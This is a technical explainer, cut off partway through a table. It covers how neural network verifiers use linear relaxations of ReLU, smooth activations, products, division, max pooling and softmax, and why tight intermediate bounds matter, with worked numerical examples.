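# Linear relaxation of neural-network nonlinearities and the intermediate bounds it requires

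## Bounding a network's output over a set of inputs

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Verifiers that scale to large networks work with bounds, which are proven limits on the network's output over that region. To compute them, they replace each nonlinear operation in the network with a linear relaxation, which is a pair of linear functions, one above the operation and one below it. The relaxation is valid only over a known interval of the operation's input, so a verifier needs proven limits on values inside the network before it can bound the output. These limits are called intermediate bounds, and their tightness largely determines what the verifier can prove.

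### The verification problem

In its simplest form, a verification problem is to check whether a function F computed by a network satisfies F(x) > 0 for every x in a box B, which gives each input coordinate its own interval. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use this form for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and reduce many questions about the stability and safety of neural controllers to it. The claim that an output f(x) stays below a threshold t also has this form, with F = t − f.

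The standard example is an image classifier, which computes one score per class and chooses the label with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels a handwritten 7, and each pixel can then become lighter or darker by at most ε. The resulting images fill a box around the original. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines the network as robust on this box if the score for "7" exceeds the score for every other digit at every point in it. This gives nine claims of the form F(x) > 0, one for each other digit.

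Testing images one by one cannot show that the network classifies every image in the box correctly, because there are too many of them. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2^784 images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). A directed search does better than blind sampling but can still miss misclassified images. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradient towards a misclassified image while staying inside the box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a case with ε = 0.1 in which 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts found only images that the network still labels "eight", although exhaustive search found one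 that it labels "two".

Testing gives a lower bound on a network's worst-case error, and a proof gives an upper bound. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verified a neural decoder that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. The largest error they observed on real hardware was 0.082, and the bound they proved was 0.128. The true worst case lies between the two, provided the radio channel stayed within the noise they modelled.

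### Why exact answers are expensive

Each layer of a feedforward network takes the previous layer's output vector a, computes z = Wa + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector, and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of z. The entries of z are called pre-activations. The most common nonlinear function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The ReLUs make the problem hard. Once we fix which of them receive positive values and which receive negative ones, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can check the claim in polynomial time. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n such patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that splits on a ReLU only when it has to. They used it to prove several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, for example that a network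 never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that even at this size, Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest change to one input that alters the network's decision.

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the argument and repaired them. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given set, so proving safety means proving that the answer is "no". To show that the question is in NP, Sälzer and Lange guess a phase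 for each ReLU and solve the linear program that remains. Katz and colleagues had instead guessed an input, without showing that a suitable input always has a short enough description.

The hardness proof encodes logical formulas as networks. If x1, x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU computes a logical "or". Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant. This second result matters in practice because many ReLUs in a real network don't require separate cases. If a verifier can prove that a pre-activation lies in an interval [l, u] with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is linear on the whole region. The verifier has to consider separate cases only for unstable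 neurons, which have l < 0 < u.

Approximating the answer is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers the smallest change to an input that alters the label, measured by the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this quantity to within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons. The theorem covers only that measure of change, but it suggests that fast bounds are not, in general, guaranteed to be close to the true values.

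Practical verifiers therefore keep soundness but give up either completeness or speed. A bound is sound if no input in the region violates it, and a verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. A verifier is complete if it can prove every true claim. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines both terms along these lines. An incomplete verifier computes a sound lower bound on F. If the bound is positive, the claim holds. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because either the network violates the claim or the bound is too loose. A complete verifier eventually returns a proof or a genuine counterexample, but its running time can grow exponentially.

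The two kinds usually work together. A typical run of α,β-CROWN, as Li and colleagues describe it, starts with a PGD search for counterexamples, then does one pass of incomplete bounding, and only then uses branch and bound, which splits the region into parts and bounds each separately. The quality of the fast bounds therefore matters even when the goal is an exact answer.

### Interval bound propagation

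The cheapest sound method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a separate interval for each neuron forward through the layers. Let the previous layer's outputs lie between the vectors m and M, entry by entry. Write W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then the pre-activations z = Wa + b lie between

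l = W⁺m + W⁻M + b

u = W⁺M + W⁻m + b

The split by sign is necessary because a negative weight gives its smallest product when the input is largest. ReLU never decreases, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which is the input interval for the next layer. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

A small network, modelled on the worked example of Singh and colleagues, shows the downside of this saving. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and two hidden layers of two neurons each.

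| Quantity | Definition | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| a1, a2 | ReLU(h1), ReLU(h2) | [0, 2] each | [0, 2] each |
| p1 | a1 + a2 − 1 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] |
| p2 | a1 − a2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| y | ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2) | [0, 5] | [0, 3] |

For p2, the weights are 1 and −1, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. For p1, both weights are 1, and the upper bound is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The upper bound on y is therefore ReLU(3) + ReLU(2) = 5, while the true maximum is 3, at x1 = x2 = 1. IBP therefore cannot prove that y stays below 4, although the claim is true.

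The excess in the upper bound on y comes entirely from the loose intermediate bound on p1. IBP adds the maxima of a1 and a2 as if one input could produce both, but a1 = 2 occurs only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and a2 = 2 occurs only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. The sum a1 + a2 never exceeds 2, because it equals 2·x1 where h1 and h2 are both positive, and elsewhere at most one of a1 and a2 is above zero. So p1 is at most 1. With the interval [−1, 1] for p1 instead of [−1, 3], the same last step would give y ≤ 1 + 2 = 3, which is exact.

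In deep networks such losses compound, and for normally trained networks IBP often gives trivial bounds, according to the online guide *Bound Propagation Approaches*. But when Gowal and colleagues included the IBP bound in the training objective, the networks adapted until the bound was fairly tight. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, this cut the share of test images without a robustness proof from a previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. This only helps if one controls the training, so verifying an already trained network requires a better method.

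### Keeping track of shared inputs

The guide illustrates this loss with two neurons that both equal x0, which lies in [−1, 1]. Their difference is always zero, but subtracting their intervals gives [−2, 2]. To avoid this, the verifier stores each neuron as an expression in the input and subtracts the expressions, which gives x0 − x0 = 0. It computes numeric bounds only at the end, by taking the worst value of the final expression over the input box, a step called concretisation. In the example network, adding the intervals of h1 and h2 gives [−4, 4], while adding their expressions gives 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2].

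Gowal and colleagues already use some of this in IBP. They merge the network's last linear layer with the linear claim about its outputs before computing an interval for either. This tightens the bound because two consecutive linear maps combine into one without loss.

A ReLU interrupts the process, because max(0, x1 + x2) is not a linear function of the input. Linear relaxation replaces the ReLU with two lines, one above it and one below, which keeps the expressions linear but introduces some slack. For h1, which lies in [−2, 2], the line h1/2 + 1 is a valid upper bound and meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval. Outside this interval, the line falls below the ReLU. At a pre-activation of 3, for example, the line is 2.5 and the ReLU is 3, so a proof that used this line on a wider range could have a false conclusion.

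Linear relaxation is a way to prove bounds, but it needs proven bounds before it can start. To bound y, a verifier needs lines for the ReLUs at p1 and p2, and therefore intervals for p1 and p2. Bounding p1 is itself a verification problem on a shorter network, and it needs intervals for h1 and h2. The recursion stops there because h1 and h2 are linear in the input, so the box gives their ranges directly. Li and colleagues describe this recursion as the simplest and tightest of several ways to get the intermediate bounds. IBP intervals would also be sound and take much less computation, but they are wider, which forces looser lines and in turn widens the intervals of every later layer. Salman and colleagues observe that a practical network can have millions of neurons, so the recursion can require solving millions of subproblems before the verifier can bound the output.

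Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a linear relaxation of ReLU to help an exact solver, computing initial intervals with interval arithmetic and then tightening them by solving two linear programs per neuron. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used the same relaxation to train robust networks. They identified computing the "crucial" bounds l and u as one of two remaining obstacles, and computed them layer by layer with backward passes through a modified network instead of a linear-programming solver. In 2018, Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lin, which handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. Zhang and colleagues followed with CROWN, which allows the upper and lower lines to have different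 slopes and covers activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. In 2019, Singh and colleagues developed a very similar procedure, DeepPoly, from the theory of program analysis. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, named this family of methods LiRPA, for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds for general network architectures automatically, much as deep learning software derives gradients, and α,β-CROWN uses it to compute bounds.

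## Linear bounds for one ReLU

The linear relaxation of a ReLU depends only on the intermediate bounds l and u on its pre-activation z. There are three cases, which Weng and colleagues used for Fast-Lin in 2018 and which α,β-CROWN still uses in the 2026 description by Li and colleagues:

- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0 on the whole interval. Both lines are the constant 0, and the relaxation is exact.
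- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z unchanged. Both lines are z, and the relaxation is again exact.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph bends at zero, so no single line matches it, and the upper and lower lines have to differ.

All the error comes from unstable neurons, and the rest of this section is about them.

### The upper line

On [l, u], the graph of an unstable ReLU has a flat piece from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising piece from (0, 0) to (u, u). The upper line joins the two outer ends. It climbs by u over a width of u − l and starts from height 0 at z = l, which gives

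upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

Singh and colleagues prove in their DeepPoly paper that the line u(z − l)/(u − l) is an upper bound on the ReLU. For negative z, the ReLU is 0 and the line is at least 0 because z ≥ l. For z ≥ 0, the ReLU is z, so the bound requires z ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Multiplying both sides by u − l and cancelling uz leaves −lz ≤ −lu, which is true because −l is positive and z ≤ u.

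The line through (l, 0) and (u, u) is the lowest valid upper line everywhere on the interval. Any upper line must have height at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u, and a line that is no lower than another at both ends is no lower in between. Zhang and colleagues point out that steeper lines through (l, 0) are also valid, but they give looser bounds. The tightest upper line is therefore determined by l and u.

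### The lower line and the triangle

The lower line can be any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most 0 for negative z and at most z for positive z.

Lines outside this family are never better. A valid lower line can't be above 0 at z = 0, so if its slope is between 0 and 1, the parallel line through the origin is at least as high. A line steeper than 1 can't be above u at z = u, and it drops faster than z to the left of that point, so the line z is at least as high on the whole interval. A line with negative slope can't be above 0 at z = l and falls from there, so the constant 0 is at least as high. Choosing a lower line therefore only requires choosing the slope parameter α.

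The two extreme slopes give the inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, where a is the ReLU's output. Together they are equivalent to a ≥ max(0, z), so the lower boundary is the ReLU itself. Adding the upper line encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is Ehlers's triangle relaxation. It is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, because any convex region containing the graph must contain the three corners and hence the whole triangle. Salman and colleagues stress that the triangle is optimal in this sense only for a single nonlinear step, not for the network as a whole.

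A single lower line can't match the triangle's lower edge, which bends at zero. The line αz lies below the ReLU by −αl at the left end of the interval and by (1 − α)u at the right end. No single α removes both errors, because the first is zero only at α = 0 and the second only at α = 1.

One could keep both lower lines, but Singh and colleagues explain why this quickly becomes unmanageable when a verifier substitutes expressions through the layers. In the example network, p1 = a1 + a2 − 1. With two lower lines for each of a1 and a2, substitution produces four lower bounds on p1:

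- −1
- h1 − 1
- h2 − 1
- h1 + h2 − 1

Keeping both lower lines for each input would give a neuron with p positive incoming weights 2^p lower bounds, and each could multiply again in the next layer. A linear-programming solver avoids this by keeping the triangle's three inequalities for each unstable neuron and searching over all of them jointly, but it is slower. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that the triangle needs an iterative solver, while Fast-Lin's pair of lines gives bounds in closed form. Fast methods therefore keep one lower line per neuron and need a rule for choosing its slope.

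### Rules for choosing the slope

Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). The upper and lower bounds on the network's output then have the same coefficients on the input and differ only in their constants, so the verifier can compute the coefficients once and use them for both.

The verifier DeepZ arrives at the same lines for a different reason. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), represent each value in the network as a zonotope, which here means a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1]. A ReLU's output becomes

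λz + μ + με

where ε is a new noise symbol. As ε varies, this expression sweeps out a band of constant height 2μ around a line of slope λ, so the upper and lower edges are necessarily parallel. They prove that among all valid bands of this kind, the one with λ = u/(u − l) has the smallest area. On [−1, 3], for example, a band of slope 0 has area 12, a band of slope 1 has area 4, and the band of slope 3/4 has area 3. The slope-0 band is simply the box that IBP would use.

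DeepZ and Fast-Lin use the same two lines, so they should prove the same properties. They did in a test on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, where DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. Neurify, another verifier from 2018, also uses parallel lines, according to Salman and colleagues.

CROWN and DeepPoly drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. They keep the same upper line and choose whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 encloses the smaller area. To see why only these two slopes need checking, take the region between the upper line and αz. Its height is −αl at the left end and (1 − α)u at the right end, so it is a trapezoid with area

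(u − l)/2 · (u − α(u + l))

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If u > −l, the area shrinks as α grows, so the best slope is 1. If u < −l, the best slope is 0. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) gives this proof for a verifier of networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

| Lower edge | Used by | Area | Area on [−1, 3] |
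|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z), the triangle | Linear-programming verifiers | −lu/2 | 1.5 |
| z, slope 1 | CROWN and DeepPoly if u > −l | −l(u − l)/2 | 2 |
| uz/(u − l), parallel | Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify | −lu | 3 |
| 0, slope 0 | CROWN and DeepPoly if u < −l | u(u − l)/2 | 6 |

The parallel line never gives a smaller area than the better of slopes 0 and 1, because its own slope is strictly between them and the area is linear in the slope. The adaptive rule also did better in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest perturbation CROWN could prove harmless was up to 26% larger than the largest for Fast-Lin.

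### Why the smallest area need not give the best bound

When u = −l, every slope encloses the same area. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the CROWN and DeepPoly rules as equivalent, but in this case CROWN takes slope 1 and DeepPoly takes slope 0.

The example network has two such ties, since h1 and h2 both lie in [−2, 2]. With slope 0, the lower bound on p1 = a1 + a2 − 1 is −1, which is exact. With slope 1, the lower bound is h1 + h2 − 1 = 2·x1 − 1, which has a minimum of −3. Two relaxations with the same area can therefore give different intermediate bounds.

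A smaller area can even give a worse bound. Take one ReLU with z in [−1, 3] and output a, and suppose the verifier needs lower bounds on a, on a − z/2 and on a − z. Expressions like the last two come up all the time, because other neurons depend on the same inputs, and some architectures also add a layer's input directly to its output. The true minimum of all three expressions is 0. Replacing a by αz and taking the worst value over the interval gives these bounds:

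| Slope α | Area | Bound on a | Bound on a − z/2 | Bound on a − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 1/2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3/4 (parallel) | 3 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Slope 1 has the smallest area but gives the worst lower bound on a itself, −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Slope 0 has three times the area and gives the exact bound, 0. For a − z, slope 1 is exact and slope 0 is the worst. For a − z/2, the best slope is 1/2, which none of the rules would give here. The triangle relaxation gives the exact bound, 0, in all three cases.

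Area adds up the error over the whole interval, while a bound depends on the error at the worst point. The location of that point depends on the rest of the expression, so a rule that uses only l and u cannot account for it. The best slope for the same neuron can therefore differ between targets. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly keeps separate slopes for the output's lower and upper bounds.

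*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that linear programming with the triangle relaxation typically gives much tighter bounds than backward bound propagation with slopes chosen by a fixed rule. It also notes that, for the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same output bound as the linear program. A single lower line per neuron can therefore match the triangle if its slope suits the bound being computed, and later verifiers search for such slopes by numerical optimisation.

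### How the error depends on the interval

No choice of slope affects the upper line, whose error depends on l and u alone. That error is zero at both ends of the interval and largest at z = 0, where the ReLU bends. There the ReLU is 0 and the line has height

gap at zero: −lu/(u − l)

The gap at z = 0 gives the triangle's area. A vertical cut there splits the triangle into two smaller ones, with the gap as a shared side and widths −l and u. Their total area is half the gap times u − l, which is −lu/2.

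Three intervals for p1 in the example network show the effect of tighter bounds. Backward bound propagation here uses slope 0 for both first-layer ReLUs.

| Interval for p1 | Where it comes from | Gap at zero | Triangle area |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | IBP | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| [−1, 2] | Backward bound propagation | 0.67 | 1 |
| [−1, 1] | True range | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tighter intermediate bounds reduce both measures, but even the exact range leaves a gap of 0.5 because p1 takes both signs. Removing the error for such a neuron requires splitting the problem into cases.

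The interval's position matters as well as its width. Without the −1 in the definition of p1, IBP would give the interval [0, 4]. This is as wide as [−1, 3], but it doesn't cross zero, so the relaxation would be exact.

The error also shrinks gradually as an interval approaches this point. The gap equals −l multiplied by u/(u − l), a fraction below 1, so it is smaller than −l and, by the same argument, smaller than u. On [−0.01, 3], for instance, the gap is just under 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as l does.

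The lower line behaves equally well if its slope adapts to the interval. On [−0.01, 3], the area between the upper and lower lines is about 0.015 if the lower line has slope 1, and 0.03 if it is parallel to the upper line. If a verifier always used slope 0, the area would be about 4.5 and would drop to zero only when l reached 0 and the neuron became stable.

The bound nearer to zero therefore affects the gap more, and a small improvement to it can reduce the gap more than a large improvement to the other bound. Starting from [−1, 3], lowering u by 0.5 reduces the gap from 0.75 to 0.71, while raising l by 0.5 reduces it to 0.43.

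Loose intermediate bounds do the most avoidable damage when they put a neuron in the wrong case. Suppose a pre-activation actually ranges over [0.1, 2], but the verifier has only proved that it lies in [−0.4, 2.5]. The ReLU is linear on every input in the region, yet the verifier must treat it as unstable and accept a gap of about 0.34. This error comes entirely from the intermediate bounds, and proving l ≥ 0 would eliminate it. The extra unstable neuron can also slow the verifier. In DeepZ, each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol that the verifier must propagate through every later layer, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues found that this made the running time grow with the size of the perturbation.

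## Linear bounds for smooth activations, products and softmax

A ReLU needs a relaxation only if its interval crosses zero, but smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are not linear on any interval, so every neuron adds some error, however tight its intermediate bounds are. Transformers also multiply and divide values inside the network, which requires linear bounds in two or more variables. Like the ReLU relaxation, all these relaxations require proven bounds on the operation's inputs.

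### Chords and tangents

A chord joins the two ends of the graph, at z = l and z = u. A tangent touches the graph at one point and has the same slope there. Where a function is convex (curves upwards), the chord lies above the graph and every tangent lies below it. Where it is concave, the reverse is true.

Tanh is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. On [0, 2], the chord 0.48z is therefore the highest valid lower line at every point. The upper line can be the tangent at any point of the interval, and the choice of point is a free parameter, like the slope α of a ReLU's lower line.

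The tangent at the midpoint minimises the area between the two lines. The area under a line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, and a valid upper line cannot be below the graph there.

### Intervals that contain the inflection point

Tanh switches from convex to concave at its inflection point, z = 0, so the chord can cross the graph on an interval that contains 0. For example, the chord on [−1, 2] has slope 0.575, but tanh has slope 0.42 at the left end. The graph therefore starts out below the chord and later rises above it, so the chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

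The upper line instead starts at the left endpoint, (−1, −0.762), and touches the concave part of the graph. Its tangent point t solves

σ′(t)(t − l) = σ(t) − σ(l)

where σ is the activation function. For tanh on [−1, 2] this gives t ≈ 0.46 and a slope of about 0.82. The lower line passes through the right endpoint, (2, 0.964), and touches the convex part near −0.77, with a slope of about 0.58. The two lines are roughly 0.82z + 0.05 and 0.58z − 0.20.

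The upper line is valid on the concave part because it is a tangent there. On [−1, 0] the graph is convex, so it lies below the segment joining its ends. The upper line is at least as high as this segment at both ends, so it is valid there too. The lower line is valid by the mirror-image argument.

Sometimes the tangent point falls outside the interval. On [−0.5, 2], for example, the lower line would have to touch the curve at −0.77. The chord is a valid lower line in this case, so the verifier uses it instead.

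The equation for t has no simple solution, but bisection can approximate t. The left side minus the right side decreases monotonically from 0.24 at t = 0 to −1.51 at t = 2. Testing t = 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 narrows the solution to [0.375, 0.5]. The search must return the upper endpoint, because the tangent at 0.5 stays above the graph, while the tangent at 0.375 dips below it near z = −1.

A verifier can replace the search with a lookup table of tangent points computed in advance for a grid of values, because the upper tangent point depends only on l and the lower one only on u. The upper point moves right as l decreases, so the entry for the next grid value below l still gives a valid upper bound.

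Tangents further to the right are also valid upper lines. They fit the right end of the interval better and the left end worse:

| Upper line touches at | Slope | Gap at z = −1 | Gap at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.5, the midpoint | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 0 |

As with the ReLU, the best tangent point depends on the rest of the expression, so a verifier can search between 0.46 and 2 for the one that gives the best final bound.

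A fixed rule for choosing the lines can work well on one network and badly on another. DeepPoly avoids searching for a tangent point by giving both lines the smaller of the two endpoint slopes, which is 0.07 for tanh on [−1, 2], while CROWN uses tangents. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared the two on 100 MNIST images per network in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verified 38 images and CROWN 18, but with nine layers, DeepPoly verified 18 and CROWN 44. CROWN verified more images than DeepPoly on all four sigmoid networks.

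### How the error shrinks with the interval

Let M be the largest absolute value of the second derivative σ″ on [l, u]. The difference between the function and its chord is zero at both ends, and at any z between them its size is

|σ″(ξ)| · (z − l)(u − z)/2

for some point ξ in the interval. The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals (u − l)²/4. This gives

chord error ≤ (u − l)² M/8

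Halving the interval therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, or to less if the sharpest curvature falls in the other half. For tanh, M is at most 0.77:

| Interval | Bound on the chord error | Actual chord error |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| [0, 1] | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| [1, 2] | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The error bound for a tangent also shrinks with the square of the interval's width. A tangent at t is off by at most M(z − t)²/2 at z, so its error bound over the interval is the same as the chord's if t is the midpoint and four times as large if t is an endpoint. These bounds also hold on intervals that contain the inflection point.

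A ReLU's error shrinks more slowly than tanh's as long as the interval contains the bend. On an interval of width w centred on zero, the gap is w/4, so halving the width halves the gap. At a width of 0.1, the ReLU's gap is 0.025, while the chord error of tanh is below 0.001. Tighter intermediate bounds help every tanh neuron a little, and splitting a neuron into cases also reduces its error, but neither makes the relaxation exact, as they can for a ReLU.

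### GELU and sine

GELU, an activation function common in Transformers, is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It looks like a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip below zero. It is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range, so a wide interval can contain two inflection points.

Shi and colleagues treat an interval on one side of zero like the tanh case, since it contains at most one inflection point. If the interval crosses zero, they use the chord as the upper line. This is valid because Φ increases: GELU lies below the two segments that join the origin to its endpoints, and the chord lies above both segments. At zero, the gap between the chord and the graph is

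−lu/(u − l) · (Φ(u) − Φ(l))

which is the ReLU's gap times a factor below 1. On [−1, 3] it is 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the ReLU. The lower line is a tangent. Binary search finds the tangents that pass through the left and right ends of the graph, and any tangent point between these two is valid.

Sine changes convexity at every multiple of π. Li and colleagues describe the simple cases within one period. If the input interval lies in [0, π], where sine is concave, the chord is the lower bound and a tangent is the upper bound. In [−π, 0] sine is convex, so the roles are reversed. If the interval crosses zero, they use tangents for both bounds.

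On a longer interval with several peaks and troughs, the constant line −1 is a valid lower bound and touches the graph at every trough. Shi and colleagues let this line tilt. A falling line touches the graph just before the first trough, and a rising line touches it just after the last. The line can tilt in either direction until it meets the graph at an end of the interval. Binary search finds both limits.

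Linear bounds on sine are very loose over wide intervals. Its second derivative reaches 1, so at a width of 4 the error formula gives 2, which is the whole range of the function. The effect shows in tests by Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs) that plain CROWN could not verify. With optimised lines, α,β-CROWN verified 44 out of 100 images on a GELU network with four layers of 100 neurons, but only 4 on a sine network of the same size.

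### Products

For a product xy with x in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy], the linear bounds are planes. They follow from multiplying two quantities that can't be negative. Since x − lx ≥ 0 and y − ly ≥ 0, their product is at least zero, and expanding it gives a lower bound on xy. The other three pairs of sides work the same way. The results are the McCormick bounds:

- xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly
- xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy
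- xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy
- xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly

With x in [1, 3] and y in [−1, 2], the lower planes for the product xy are −x + y + 1 and 2x + 3y − 6, and the upper planes are 2x + y − 2 and −x + 3y + 3. At the centre of the box, (2, 0.5), the product is 1, while both lower planes give −0.5 and both upper planes give 2.5.

Each plane is exact along two edges of the box and has its largest error at the opposite corner. At (3, 2), where the product is 6, the first lower plane gives 0 and the second gives 6. The largest error equals the product of the two widths, here 2 × 3 = 6, so halving both widths divides the error by four.

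Backward bound propagation needs one lower plane and one upper plane. The volume under the graph can't decide between the candidates, because both lower planes leave the same volume, and so does every weighted average of them. Shi and colleagues therefore use the average

α·(first plane) + (1 − α)·(second plane)

with a free α between 0 and 1, and optimise α for the final bound. Equal weights give 0.5x + 2y − 2.5 in the example, with a largest error of 3 instead of 6.

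A more general method also produces the equal-weight plane. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, bound functions of several inputs by a first-order Taylor expansion at the centre of the box plus a proven interval for the remainder. For xy, the expansion is 0.5x + 2y − 1 and the remainder is (x − 2)(y − 0.5), which lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. Subtracting 1.5 from the expansion gives the plane above. The method works for any function with bounded second derivatives, and they split the box where the remainder is too large.

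The McCormick bounds treat x and y as independent, which makes them loose when the two are related. If a verifier computes x² on [−1, 1] as the product of x with itself, the two lower planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Each has a minimum of −3, and their equal-weight average is the constant −1. The tangent to x² at zero gives the exact minimum, 0.

### Division and max pooling

A verifier can bound x/y as the product of x and 1/y. The reciprocal is convex for positive y, so the chord is an upper bound and a tangent is a lower bound. The largest chord error is (1/√l − 1/√u)², where l and u now bound y. With u = 2, this error is 0.09 for l = 1, 0.5 for l = 0.5 and 6.0 for l = 0.1.

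Loose intermediate bounds can therefore cause more error here than in any activation function. If the true denominator never falls below 1 but the verifier has only proved that it exceeds 0.1, the error is about 70 times larger than necessary. If the proven lower bound is zero or negative, there is no valid upper line.

Max pooling, common in image networks, takes the largest value in a small group. For two values,

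max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

so the ReLU lines apply to the difference y − x. Let x lie in [0, 2] and y in [1, 4]. The difference lies in [−1, 4], and the upper plane is 0.2x + 0.8y + 0.8. The constant 4 is another valid upper bound. At (0, 1), where the maximum is 1, the plane gives 1.6 and the constant gives 4. At (2, 4) the plane gives 4.4 and the constant is exact. The lower plane can be x, y or any weighted average of them.

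The relaxation is exact if the verifier can prove y ≥ x throughout the region. Even when the intervals of x and y overlap, it may prove this by writing both as expressions in the input and subtracting them. Larger groups require repeating this step, with new intermediate bounds each time.

### Softmax and attention

A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches. In an attention head, each token gets a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The head computes a score s_j for each token j from the dot product of the current token's query with token j's key. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function,

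a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

and outputs the weighted average of the values. A verifier that breaks this down into elementary operations has to relax the products in the scores, the exponentials, the division and the products of weights and values. The vision Transformers that Shi and colleagues verified contain products, divisions, squares, square roots, exponentials and ReLUs.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given an interval for each score, it finds the minimum of a weighted sum c_1·a_1 + … + c_K·a_K, where the a_i are the softmax outputs and the coefficients c_i are fixed. If all scores but one are fixed, this sum only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases. The sum therefore reaches its minimum with every score at an end of its interval, which leaves 2^K combinations to consider.

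Sorting the coefficients reduces these to K + 1. To make the weighted average small, tokens with small coefficients should get as much weight as possible and the rest as little as possible, so the only question is where to draw the line. Take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 3 whose exponentiated scores all lie in [1, 4]:

| Tokens at their upper limit | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 4/3 |
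| The first | 4/6 |
| The first two | 7/9 |
| All three | 4/3 |

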